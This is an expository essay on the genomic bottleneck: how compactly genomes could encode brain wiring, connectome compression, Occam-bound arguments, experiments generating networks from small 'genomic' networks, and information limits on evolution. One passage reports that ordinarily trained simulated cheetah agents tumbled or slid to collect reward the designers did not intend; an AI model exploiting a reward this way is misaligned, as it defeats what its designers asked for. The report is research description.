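An entry in the table records that cells of one type connect to cells of another, but not which cells connect or how many synapses they form. This loss matters most in the parts of the brain that process vision, which contain more than half of the fly's neurons. Many types there repeat in columns, and a cell has to connect to partners in the right column, so the table also needs a neighbor rule. The table loses much less information about rare types. Among the matched types, 59% have a single cell on each side of the brain, so the type practically identifies the cell. Most of the saving therefore comes from the minority of types with many cells.

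The genome also has to produce the neuron types. Each side of the fly's central brain has about 120 stem cells. Each stem cell has a distinctive combination of active genes and produces neurons in a precise order. The resulting groups of neurons differ in size by only about 3% between left and right. A neuron's stem cell and birth order can thus provide much of its label.

Rules about cell types can cope with an unexpected number of cells, whereas a fixed list would have no entries for extra ones. Schlegel and colleagues compared this fly with an earlier map of about half of another fly's brain. This fly's mushroom body had nearly 2,600 main neurons on each side, while the other's had only 1,917 on the mapped side. Cells of the type with the most extra cells each took input from fewer than six kinds of smell neuron in this fly, compared with almost nine in the other. As a group, they received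 about the same share of the available input in both flies.

### How regular real wiring is

Schlegel and colleagues also measured how much of the wiring recurs from brain to brain, using two hemispheres from one fly and most of one from another. Of the connections between cell types in the second fly, 53% also appeared in the first. The match between the two sides of the first fly's brain was only slightly higher, at about 60%. Stronger connections recurred far more often. A connection with a single synapse in the second fly had a 16% chance of appearing on both sides of the first, while connections of more than ten synapses appeared in the other hemispheres over 90% of the time. These strong connections contain about 79% of all synapses.

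The exact strength of these connections is less reliable. Connections with 30 synapses in one fly averaged 29 in the other, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. Errors in the maps explain part of the variation. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that a genome could store approximate strengths for the strong connections between types and leave out most of the weak ones, which would reduce the storage needed by orders of magnitude. The recurrence fits that suggestion, but as in the worm, we can't tell from similar wiring whether the genome holds rules or a list.

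Compression measures regularity more directly. Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, applied it to 24 wiring diagrams of whole nervous systems and parts of them, all from small animals. Their starting point was a code that treats every arrangement of the connections as equally likely. For N neurons and E connections, it takes about

log₂ C(N(N − 1), E) bits

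where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. They then looked for shorter codes that exploit three kinds of regularity: some neurons have many more connections than others, connections often run in both directions, and small circuits of three to five neurons recur. The codes had to reproduce every connection exactly. All 24 diagrams became shorter, by amounts that range from about 6% to 38% of the starting code.

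| Wiring diagram | Neurons | Connections | Bits saved | Share of starting code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, head at hatching | 187 | 856 | 354 | 6% |
| Worm, nervous system | 309 | 2,955 | 2,167 | 11% |
| Fly larva, whole brain | 2,952 | 110,140 | 149,521 | 18% |
| Adult fly, right mushroom body | 4,513 | 247,863 | 429,773 | 22% |
| Adult fly, right smell center | 761 | 36,901 | 76,007 | 38% |

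Repeated small circuits saved only 28,793 bits in the fly larva, about 3% of the starting code, and the method found no such circuits in the worm's head.

These savings are tiny compared with the 600,000-fold reduction that a list of human connections would need. They are also a lower limit on how far the wiring can be compressed, because the method ignores where neurons are and how they grew, and it has to reproduce every accident of development, which a genome doesn't. Bénichou and colleagues interpret the regularity as an effect of the genomic bottleneck, but that is doubtful for these animals. Even before these savings, the code for the larva's brain takes about 850,000 bits, and the fly's genome can hold 360 million. Lack of room therefore didn't force this wiring to be regular, and the way nervous systems grow may be enough to explain it.

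If molecular tags guide wiring, gene activity should predict connections. Baruch and colleagues tested this in the worm, using 251 genes. They trained a program to predict whether one neuron sends signals to another through a chemical synapse. They used only pairs with a known connection of some kind, so that both cells were certainly within reach. The score was how often the program would rank a real synapse above an absent one, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on pairs it had not seen. On randomized data it scored 0.71, perhaps because some neurons have more synapses than others and a program can learn that from any set of labels. The genes themselves therefore account for only the difference between the two scores, a real but modest improvement.

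Some of the rules it found were very short. For example, if the receiving neuron uses the gene *hmr-1* and the sending neuron doesn't use *npr-1*, the probability of a synapse is 0.92. The *hmr-1* protein helps cells stick together, so it is a plausible tag. But another gene in the rules, *glr-1*, encodes part of a receptor for a chemical signal, and a neuron might need that receptor because it has the synapse.

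### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney object to describing the genome as a blueprint, because no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the brain in the way that part of a blueprint corresponds to part of a building. They also find "program" misleading, since it suggests explicit instructions that run in a fixed order. A recipe is closer, because a cook sets up the conditions and leaves the rest to chemistry, but they consider it too vague to build a theory on.

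Their alternative comes from machine learning. An autoencoder is an artificial network with a narrow middle. Its encoder compresses an image, say of a horse, into a short set of numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an image. Training reduces the difference between the two images. Because the middle is too narrow to hold every pixel, the network has to capture what horses have in common. In a variational autoencoder, the numbers describe a range of possibilities, so the decoder can produce new images of horses that resemble the old ones. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the numbers in the middle, development to the decoder and evolution to the encoder.

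The comparison makes sense of some facts that would be puzzling if the genome were a blueprint. Thousands of genetic differences each have a small effect on a typical trait, and each difference affects many traits. Yet animal breeders regularly change one trait by selection without disturbing the rest. Similarly, in some networks that generate faces, changing a particular combination of internal numbers makes a face older without altering its other features, even though no single number represents age. The comparison also suggests mathematical tools. Biologists already use equations and trained networks to model how genes switch one another on and off and how cells settle into stable types.

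Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to an autoencoder but don't claim that it literally is one. The comparison is weakest for the encoder. An autoencoder's encoder turns an input, such as an image of a horse, into a code, but no biological process turns an adult brain into the corresponding DNA. Selection keeps the genomes whose carriers reproduce, however little those carriers resemble their ancestors. Development also differs from an ordinary decoder, because the embryo builds its own decoding machinery as it grows and changes it each time a new kind of cell appears.

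The designer of an autoencoder also chooses to make its middle narrow, and can measure exactly how much information passes through it. Mitchell and Cheney don't measure this for the genome, and they list the pressures that would drive evolution to compress as an open question.

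## Whether compression through a small genome improves generalization

Baum (2004) based a theory of the mind on the small size of the genome, fifteen years before Zador named the genomic bottleneck. In *What is Thought?*, he argues that thinking consists of running a compact program, and that the program suits the world because it is compact. He compares DNA to the program's source code and the brain to the executable that a machine runs.

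A short program can cover many situations only by reusing its parts, and parts that work in many situations tend to match something real. For example, a routine for following an object that passes behind another would help an animal chase prey and also keep track of its young. A long program has room for a separate routine for each case, and each may depend on details that will be different next time. So Baum expects a compact, working program to consist of reusable modules that capture real features of the world.

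Laakso (2004), in a review also titled *What Is Thought?*, objected that file-compression software such as WinZip shrinks files without capturing any meaning, and that Baum gives no reason to think a better WinZip would be different. The objection is right about compression alone. A zipped file only reproduces the original, whereas Baum's program also has to act effectively, including in situations that none of its ancestors met. Baum's argument therefore needs a reason why a short program that has worked so far should keep working.

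### The Occam bound

Baum's answer comes from a result in learning theory. Suppose that a program L bits long answers m examples correctly. If the examples are independent of one another and come from the same source as future cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program's error rate on future cases satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

To prove the bound, consider a program that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of answering all m examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are 2^L programs of L bits, so the chance that at least one bad program answers every example correctly is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

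For a program of 20 bits there are about a million candidates. If one of them answers 2,000 examples correctly, we can be 99% sure that its error rate is below 1%. Baum estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long, much less than the genome's full capacity of 6 billion. The same calculation then gives

m = (80,000,000 × 0.693) / 0.01 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁹

or about 5.5 billion independent trials for an error rate of 1%. The choice of δ hardly matters at this scale. A program as long as the list of human synapses would need 46 million times as many trials.

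The bound depends only on the number of candidate programs. A decoder could assign its million 20-bit codes to a million very complicated programs, and any of those programs that answered 2,000 examples correctly would have the same guarantee. A small genome therefore helps by limiting the number of possible brains, whether or not those brains look simple. But at least one candidate has to work, and with an arbitrary decoder almost certainly none would, so Baum's argument depends on development being good at turning short codes into useful brains.

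### Where evolution breaks the assumptions

Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's rough estimate that evolution went through 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans. That is far more than 5.5 billion, and also far more than the roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁷ trials that a genome listing every human synapse would need. If every creature counted as a trial, a genome of any plausible size would therefore generalize well, and the bottleneck would be unnecessary.

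The great majority of those creatures don't count as trials, because they must have been microbes, which have no brains. The bound also assumes that all m trials tested the same program, but genomes change from one generation to the next, so no animal alive today carries exactly the genome that its ancestors tested.

The trials weren't independent either. A million mice that live through the same mild winter provide much less evidence than a million mice in a million different winters. Environments may also change. Birds that evolved on islands without ground predators often fail to flee from rats and cats, and a shorter genome wouldn't have prevented this.

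Animals can also make mistakes and still leave offspring, as long as they do better than their rivals. A related bound allows for mistakes:

error ≤ observed error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

An 80-million-bit program needs about 280 billion independent trials, 50 times as many as before, to bring the second term down to one percentage point. Even this version requires a definition of an error, but selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves compared with others.

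Finally, some search process has to find the program. Trying every program of even 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Baum considers a hypothetical search that finds the best program of n bits after n⁴ attempts. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10³¹ attempts, within reach of 10³⁵ creatures. Baum is optimistic because evolution climbs hills, making a small change to a genome that already works and keeping the change if it helps. The bound also doesn't account for running time, yet a compact theory of all physics would probably be little use for designing an airplane, as Hsu (2009) points out in *Eric Baum*.

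The bound makes Baum's idea plausible but can't establish it for evolution.

### Generating a large network from a small one

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the size of the genome while keeping the task the same. In 1997 Schmidhuber searched for short programs that generate a network's connection strengths, using Levin's measure, which penalizes running time as well as length. The resulting networks generalized very well, but the method was practical only for toy problems.

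Shuvaev and colleagues, who cite that work as a precedent, used a second neural network in place of the program. Their main network, the task network, recognizes handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection.

The task network has 784 input neurons (one per pixel), 800 neurons in the middle layer and 10 output neurons (one per digit). It has 636,010 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does.

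Each neuron in the task network has a ten-digit binary label. The second, much smaller network, the genomic network, plays the part of the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so applying it to every pair produces the whole task network. (Strictly, there is a separate genomic network for each layer.) The labels come from a fixed numbering scheme, so the genome consists only of the genomic network's parameters, of which there were between 613 and 1,973.

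Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the task network briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it can.
3. Replace the task network's strengths with the genomic network's approximations, and start again.

After 500 rounds, the researchers generated a task network and tested it on new images without further training. The result gives E₀, the error term in their objective.

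### Digits, clothes and house numbers

A genome of 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a network that recognized 94% of new digits at birth. A genome of 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, generated one that recognized 79%. A random network scores 10% and a fully trained one 98%. When the researchers shuffled the generated strengths among the connections, the score fell to 10%, so the genome had encoded which connections should be strong, not just the typical range of strengths.

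These figures let us compare the Occam bound with real errors. Shuvaev and colleagues measured complexity by counting parameters, but the bound uses bits, so we assume 32 bits per parameter. We also assume that a network classifies all 60,000 training images correctly, and we set δ at 1%.

| Stored parameters | Bits | Highest error the bound allows | Actual error on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
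| 613 | 19,616 | 23% | 21% |
| 1,973 | 63,136 | 73% | 6% |
| 636,010 | 20.4 million | no limit | 2% |

The limits are hypothetical, since the compressed networks presumably made mistakes on the training images too. Still, the full network had the lowest measured error, even though the bound is lowest for the smallest genome. The full network's size doesn't guarantee that it will generalize, so some other bias in the way it learns must be responsible.

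Compression also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. With 92-fold compression, the network was 76% accurate at birth, compared with 89% for a trained network. The bottleneck therefore didn't improve generalization to new examples of the same task, so any benefit would have to be on different tasks.

Shuvaev and colleagues looked for such a benefit in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as the digits. They took networks generated by a genome trained on digits and trained them on the clothes. These networks learned slightly more slowly than randomly initialized ones, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspect that the genome had overfitted because recognizing digits is so simple. But the bottleneck is supposed to prevent overfitting, and if they are right, it didn't do so even at 322-fold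 compression.

Results were better on photographs of house numbers. A randomly initialized network needed about 20 passes through these images to learn them, while a network that started with all the connection strengths of a trained CIFAR-10 network needed one. A network generated from the CIFAR-10 genome did just as well, although that genome had 92 times fewer parameters, so compression preserved the benefit of the earlier training but didn't increase it.

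Compression did help when the researchers transferred only the early layers and left the rest random. With a first layer from the genome, a network reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when the first layer was a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The bottleneck may discard whatever contributes little to the original task, CIFAR-10. In the early layers, that detail was probably useless for house numbers too. The last layers distinguish cats from airplanes, which CIFAR-10 requires, so compression would keep those distinctions even though they interfere with learning house numbers.

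The generated networks also learned CIFAR-10 no faster than random networks. They started with a higher score and followed the same learning curve from that point. In a simple model of the head-start advantage that Zador described, animals with high innate performance completely replaced the others within several dozen generations.

### Video games and a simulated cheetah

Networks that played two Atari video games could be compressed far more. The BeamRider network, which had 3.3 million parameters, kept almost all of its skill at 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold. Results for SpaceInvaders were similar. The original networks were probably much larger than the games required.

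In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated cheetah earns reward for moving forward quickly. Ordinary training often produced cheetahs that tumbled on their heads or slid along on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running but wasn't what the designers intended. Cheetahs generated from a compressed genome ran normally from the start.

The researchers then increased gravity by 50%. Both kinds of cheetah did badly at first, but those from the compressed genome improved within several hundred attempts, while the others took much longer because they had to unlearn their odd ways of moving. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck acted as a regularizer, a constraint that stops a learner from fitting chance details of its training.

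That may be so, but the bottleneck in this experiment was very wide. The genome had about 1,240 parameters, only 4.9 times fewer than the 6,092 in the cheetah's network, whereas deleting the least useful connections can often remove 90% of a network's parameters with little loss. The comparison was also with a cheetah trained in the ordinary way, so the alternating training procedure, rather than the small genome, might have discouraged tumbling. Nobody measured whether running has a shorter description than sliding on one's back.

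*NeuroAI for AI Safety* goes further and predicts that this kind of compression will filter out "alien errors", mistakes that no person or animal would make. One example is an image-recognition system that labels a cow as a camel because it is standing on sand. The cheetah result fits this prediction, but the cow example may not, because "sand means camel" is a very short rule that a small genome might store more easily than the shape of a camel. Whether compression removes a mistake depends on how many bits it takes to encode the mistake, and many bad shortcuts can be encoded in few bits.

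### How far the experiments are from evolution

Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure differs from evolution. Gradient descent adjusts both networks, whereas evolution has no gradient to follow. The connection strengths that a task network learns during its life also feed back into the genome. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, and real genomes don't work that way. The researchers defend the shortcut by citing the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection can gradually make a behavior innate when learning it quickly is an advantage. The result looks Lamarckian.

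This defense makes it plausible that evolution could reach similar genomes, but the experiments show only that short codes for capable networks exist and that gradient descent can find them. They can't show that evolution prefers shorter codes, because the researchers chose the genome's size.

Barabási and colleagues avoided the Lamarckian step. Their method also uses gradients, but it adjusts the wiring rules directly and discards the connection strengths after each batch of images. The rules work through genes:

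W = X O Xᵀ

X records how strongly each neuron expresses each gene, O records how the genes interact, and W is the resulting table of connection strengths. In one version, the neurons lie on a grid and each gene's expression fades with distance from a center. Each gene's expression in a layer then takes only three numbers to describe, two for the center and one for the spread, however many neurons there are.

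This version recognized more than 80% of handwritten digits with about 150 parameters, a 4,000-fold compression. But a non-biological code that combined fixed random patterns in adjustable amounts did about as well over a range of sizes. Recognizing digits evidently takes few parameters under quite different codes, so extreme compression on this task is weak evidence for any particular kind of genome. The grid, like the labels that Shuvaev and colleagues gave to pixels, also provides information about the layout of images that the genome doesn't have to store.

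A better test of generalization used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The rules had to generate a network that, given one example of each of five characters, could learn to tell them apart in two training steps. Barabási and colleagues trained the rules on 1,200 characters and tested them on the rest.

| Compression | Accuracy on new characters |
|---|---|
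| None | 89.5% |
| 10-fold | 90.5% |
| 25-fold | 89.3% |
| 500-fold | 86.1% |
| 1,000-fold | 83.2% |

These scores are each network's best. The uncompressed network peaked sooner, but then overfitted and got worse with further training, while the compressed networks stayed stable. This is good evidence that a bottleneck can prevent overfitting. An engineer who can stop training at the right moment gains only one percentage point from the bottleneck, and only at mild compression. Nothing halts evolution when performance peaks, so stability could matter more there.

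### Random wiring and damaged wiring

A genome can also leave some of the wiring to chance. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024) sorted neurons into types. For each pair of types, the genome stores the average connection strength and how much it varies, and each individual gets its own random draw of connection strengths.

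On digits and CIFAR-10, the random version did better than the earlier, non-random method at high compression but worse at low compression. Lachi and colleagues suggest that randomness may therefore be especially useful to animals with large brains. However, the earlier method's genome is a small network that takes labels as input, while the random version's is a table of cell types, so randomness may not be the only reason for the difference.

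Random wiring also lowered performance, even without compression. When every neuron had its own type, randomly wired agents earned only about 45% of an ordinary agent's reward on HalfCheetah and about 75% on Ant, a similar task with a four-legged body. Performance declined gradually as the number of types fell from 128, then dropped sharply at around 16.

The possible benefit appears when conditions change. The researchers generated 100 Ant agents from one genome and tested them on the normal body and on one with longer legs. Performance varied widely on both bodies, so a population with one genome can include individuals that happen to suit a new body. This spreads risk across individuals, which differs from Baum's idea that compact rules capture something true about the world. Spreading risk would help a species survive a sudden change even if its genome contained no general rules.

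In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) studied resistance to damage. Their networks had to remember recent digits in a stream of ones and zeros. In one task, a network reported whether the latest digit matched the digit n steps earlier. In another, it reported whether the last n digits contained an odd number of ones. Each increase in n added a copy of the same module, and a small genomic network generated the connections between modules.

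For n up to 40 and modules of 80 neurons, direct training adjusts 243,200 connections. The genomic network needed orders of magnitude fewer parameters, and the number hardly grew as the tasks got harder. The wiring it generated was also much more regular, as expected from a small network.

The researchers then added random changes to the connections between modules. In networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons, generated wiring kept working noticeably better than directly trained wiring. But the changes were the same absolute size in both kinds of network, whose connection strengths differed in scale. If the generated strengths were larger, the same change would have done less damage to them. The experiment also used the same tasks throughout, so it shows that generated wiring can tolerate noise, but not how well it would adapt to anything new. Like the others, Hamidi and colleagues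 trained the genomic network with gradients. Some of these networks took much longer than others to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

### Compressing the rules of learning

A genome can also specify how connections change with experience. Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, studied networks that begin every trial with random connections and adjust them as they go. Each adjustment follows a Hebbian rule, which depends on the activity of the two neurons that the connection joins:

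Δw = η(A oᵢ oⱼ + B oᵢ + C oⱼ + D)

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the two neurons, and Δw is the change in the strength of their connection. The genome supplies the other five numbers. The search tries random variations on a genome and moves toward the ones that do better, and nothing a network learns during a trial passes to the next generation. Both features make this method closer to evolution than the method of Shuvaev and colleagues.

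In earlier work, every connection had its own rule, which made the genome five times as large as a list of connection strengths. Palm and colleagues suspected that such rules encoded the details of one task, and that a few shared rules would generalize better. They tested this on a simulated walker with damaged or lengthened legs, and on a racing car with altered friction or a constant sideways push.

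On its normal body, a walker with one rule per connection covered an average distance of 928, while walkers with shared rules got no further than 3, or 555 with a different search method. The networks with shared rules never mastered the original task, so their failure doesn't show that shared rules generalize badly. The search had to find good rules while also deciding which connections should use them, and progress on either is hard without the other. The experiment also didn't really test a smaller genome, because assigning rules to connections took one number for every pairing of a rule with a connection.

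Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, started with a separate learning rule for every connection, improved the rules through evolutionary search, and periodically merged those that had become similar. The final agents had far fewer parameters and coped better with conditions they hadn't met during training. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) criticizes the method for needing a lot of computation and being hard to scale up.

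Evolution couldn't use this method on a brain as large as ours, because the method starts with a separate rule for every connection, and a human-sized genome couldn't hold that many. It might have done something similar when nervous systems were as small as a worm's and the genome had more than enough room for the rules. Rules that merged at that stage could then have gone on wiring larger brains.

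## What limits the information in a genome

A small genome limits what evolution can pass on only if evolution would pass on more with a larger one. In the dialogue *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the genomic bottleneck forces each person to rediscover what their parents already knew, and that people would be worse at new tasks if the bottleneck had been looser. A reader objected that most of the human genome is junk, meaning DNA whose sequence makes no difference to the organism. The reader argued that evolution could have used that space long ago if passing on more information generally helped, so a shortage of space can't be the limit.

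Zador draws the opposite conclusion from a similar fact. The human genome is about average in size for a mammal, while the marbled lungfish genome is more than 40 times larger. Our genome could evidently have been much larger, so Zador suggests that its limited capacity may be an advantage rather than a flaw. In a later article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Zador wonders whether this limit is what makes us so smart.

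Neither argument quite works, because a genome's length is a poor guide to how much useful information it holds. Closely related species can differ tenfold in genome size, and *Short, sharp summary* (2013), a blog post that lists arguments for junk DNA, takes this as a sign that most of the DNA in the larger genomes is junk. If so, the lungfish genome may hold no more usable information than ours. In addition, a shorter genome spreads if its carriers leave more offspring, so a benefit to distant descendants in new circumstances doesn't help it spread now.

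Another reader of the dialogue pointed out a different gap in the junk objection. A larger genome takes more energy to copy, and it also gives mutations more functional DNA to damage. Junk DNA suggests that copying takes little energy, but because junk has no function to lose, it isn't evidence that a genome could maintain more functional DNA despite mutations.

Other readers thought that the bottleneck had nothing to do with size. One said that genes can shape a mind only indirectly, and another that nothing an animal learns gets back into its genes. Ngo replied that the term was meant to cover several limits. It is hard to get knowledge from the parents' brains into the genome and from the genome into the children's brains, and large genomes have disadvantages. Ngo agreed that the last of these was probably not the main reason for the bottleneck. Ngo also said that the whole idea would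 be refuted if passing on more information turned out not to be very useful. Newborn deer can walk, so evolution can put that skill into a genome, and perhaps human babies lack it only because they manage well enough without it.

### Storage

To find out whether extra DNA is too expensive, biologists separate the cost of having it from whatever else it does. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation* (2018) writes the effect of an extra stretch of DNA on fitness as

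s = s_c + s_a

where s_c is the metabolic cost and s_a covers all other effects, including any benefit. For junk, s_a is close to zero, which leaves the cost.

A disadvantage affects evolution only if it is large enough to overcome genetic drift, the change in how common a variant is that occurs because some carriers happen to have more offspring than others. Drift outweighs selection when a difference in fitness is smaller than about 1/Ne, a threshold called the drift barrier. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. It is about 10,000 in vertebrates and a million in invertebrates, and across all of life the barrier varies by six orders of magnitude.

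A rough calculation for a bacterium and a human cell shows the size of this effect. Cells use a molecule called ATP for energy. According to a course lecture from Arizona State University (2022), building a cubic micrometer of cell, about the volume of one *E. coli* bacterium, takes 27 billion ATP. Suppose one more base pair takes 100 ATP, or about four billionths of that total. If the bacterium's effective population is 100 million, three extra base pairs are enough to reach the drift barrier. A human cell of 2,000 cubic micrometers takes 54 trillion ATP to build. Adding one base pair to both copies of the genome would take about four trillionths of that, so an extra stretch of DNA would have to be more than ten million base pairs long before selection could remove it for the energy it uses.

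The energy figures are disputed. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, a 2026 reply to the biologist Michael Lynch, argues that Lynch's work overstates the energy *E. coli* uses to make an amino acid, a building block of protein, by a factor of 84. The reply's own figures imply a total of about six billion ATP per bacterium. If the human cell's total energy use were reduced in the same proportion, DNA would account for a larger share of it, but the threshold would still be around three million base pairs. Making DNA also takes nitrogen and phosphorus, and *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* compares the energy and nutrient needs for phytoplankton, the drifting algae of seas and lakes. A shortage of phosphorus might well keep an alga's genome short, but it seems unlikely to limit ours.

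In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov discuss one reason why genomes might grow in species with small effective populations. All excess DNA may be slightly hazardous, because a mutation in it can occasionally do harm. In these species, selection is too weak to remove such mildly harmful DNA, so the genome grows even when the added DNA has no benefit.

Software also grew when storage became cheap. Microsoft Word, for example, once came on about ten floppy disks. Programmers can still write very compact code when they have a reason to. The shooting game .kkrieger, with several weapons, detailed scenery and a soundtrack, fits in less than 100 kilobytes, although a version built with ordinary tools would probably take a gigabyte. Selection might push genomes toward compact code in the same way if carrying extra DNA reduced fitness, but for a mammal that reduction is close to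 zero.

### Input

Even with unlimited space, evolution has to get the information in. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure this by comparing what evolves under selection with what would evolve without it:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)]

Here u is a possible DNA sequence, ψ(u) is its probability with selection, and φ(u) is its probability without selection. If selection always puts the same letter at a site where all four would otherwise be equally likely, that site holds two bits. If rerunning evolution under the same conditions would give a different letter each time, the site holds no information.

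Selection works through differences in the number of offspring, and these have a limit because no animal can have endless young. Hledík and colleagues measure the differences as a cost C, also in bits:

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

where x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is the fitness of that genotype relative to the average. If half the population has no offspring because of its genes and the other half has twice the average number, C is one bit.

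The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that a population can't gain more information per generation than this cost. By that rule, killing half the population every generation buys one bit. The physicist David MacKay and others later found that populations can do better, notably when sex shuffles genes into new combinations. Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit:

gain per generation ≤ kNC

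where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. This is far more generous than Kimura's limit, because Kimura had in effect considered only strong selection, which is wasteful. Suppose that one individual in a population of 100 carries a useful new mutation. To guarantee that it takes over at once, selection could stop everyone else from reproducing. That costs log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and gains 6.6 bits. Most of the effort goes into forcing an extremely unlikely route, a takeover in a single generation. Weak selection only tilts the odds of where the population ends up and leaves the route to chance. It gains less in total but up to 100 bits for each bit of cost.

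For humans, Hledík and colleagues assume an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of only 0.03 bits. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, so a million generations could add 600 million bits, a tenth of what the genome can hold. They think this is unlikely, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

Kimura's rule gives 0.03 bits per generation for the same amount of selection. Our ancestors have had perhaps 300,000 generations since they separated from those of chimpanzees, so Kimura's rule would allow 9,000 bits of new design for the whole body, and the newer limit would allow 180 million. Nobody knows how close real evolution comes to the newer limit. There may also be more selection than family sizes suggest, because sperm, eggs and early embryos are selected too, millions of cells at a time.

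What animals learn doesn't add to the flow of information into the genome. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that everything a generation has learned is lost when it dies, except what it passes on through culture.

Because information enters a genome slowly, a change that takes 10 new bits will generally arrive sooner than one that takes 10,000. Evolution therefore tends to make short additions to whatever it already has, although a long series of these additions can still produce a very long description.

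### Upkeep

Information also decays. A newborn has about 100 mutations that neither parent had, according to *Short, sharp summary*. Spread over two copies of three billion base pairs, that is

100 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸

mutations per site per generation. The blog post argues that this rate would be intolerable if most of the genome held important information, so only a small percentage of it can.

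The usual version of the argument compares the average person with an imaginary person who has no harmful mutations. If harmful mutations act independently and each newborn gets U new ones, the average person's fitness settles at e^(−U) of the imaginary person's. If every mutation were harmful, U would be 100, and each couple would need about 5 × 10⁴³ children for two to survive. But the same calculation with only 8% of the genome functional gives U = 8 and about 6,000 children per couple, which is also impossible, so the argument rules out too much.

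The argument mistakenly compares real people with an imaginary person who has no harmful mutations. Real people compete with one another, and they all carry harmful mutations. Suppose that each newborn gets 8 new ones and each lowers fitness by 1%. The average person then carries about 800, because at that number selection removes 8 per generation, as many as arise. Chance makes the number vary from person to person by about 28, the square root of 800. Someone with 85 fewer than average, which is rare, has about 2.3 times the average fitness. Ordinary differences in family size are large enough to allow that. Hledík and colleagues cite recent work that also found that mutation load doesn't severely limit the functional share of the genome.

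Comparisons between species are better evidence about that share. A functional site is a position in the genome where a mutation changes fitness, and selection makes such sites change more slowly than the rest. Estimates of the share of the human genome conserved in this way run from about 8% to 11%. *evolution could encode the brain in dna*, a forum discussion, compares the 8.2% of the genome that selection conserves with the 80.4% in which the ENCODE project, a large survey of human DNA, found biochemical activity in 2012.

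The gap comes from the definition of "functional". Scientific American's *Three reasons why junk DNA makes evolutionary sense* criticizes ENCODE for defining the word so loosely that it could cover nearly all DNA. Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, proposed a thought experiment about genomes much larger than ours. If they had about as many functional elements as ours, the rest of their DNA would be junk, or at least not informational. If the number rose with genome size, a lungfish would have to be vastly more complicated than a person, unless its functions were spread more thinly or the definition counted things that do little for the animal. A protein can bind to DNA without benefiting the animal, so the conserved share of the genome is the better guide to inherited design.

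At two bits per site, 8.2% of the human genome can hold about 490 million bits, and 11% can hold 660 million. The actual information content is probably lower, because several different sequences can often do the same job. A list of the human brain's synapses would be six to eight million times too long to fit in these fractions of the genome, and 600,000 times too long to fit in the whole genome.

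Hledík and colleagues also calculated how much information selection can maintain per bit of cost. Their formulas give the following for a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸.

| | Formula | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strong selection, per bit of cost | ln 2 / μ | 7 × 10⁷ |
| Weak selection with free recombination, per bit of cost | N / μ | 10¹² |
| No recombination, at any cost | about ln N / μ | 9 × 10⁸ |
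| Everything the human genome can hold | 2 bits per base pair | 6 × 10⁹ |

Maintaining 490 million bits by strong selection alone would require seven bits of selection per generation, which is as severe as letting only about one person in 130 have children. Much of our functional DNA must therefore be under weaker selection or hold less than two bits per site. Under weak selection, the theoretical limit on the information that selection can maintain is over a hundred times what the genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues caution that this limit would be lower if genes are linked or their effects depend on one another, and that they can't yet give a figure for any real species.

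Weakly selected sites can still hold a lot of information together. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 sites, each with a better and a worse variant, where every better variant raised fitness by 1%. In a population that small, drift nearly cancels a 1% advantage. Each site held only 0.088 bits, meaning it had the better variant about 67% of the time. But that raised the average number of better variants from 500 to about 670, an increase more than ten times the spread expected from chance alone. Together the sites held 88 bits, which took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation to maintain. So DNA that shows no detectable selection might together hold a fair amount of information, especially about traits that many genes influence.

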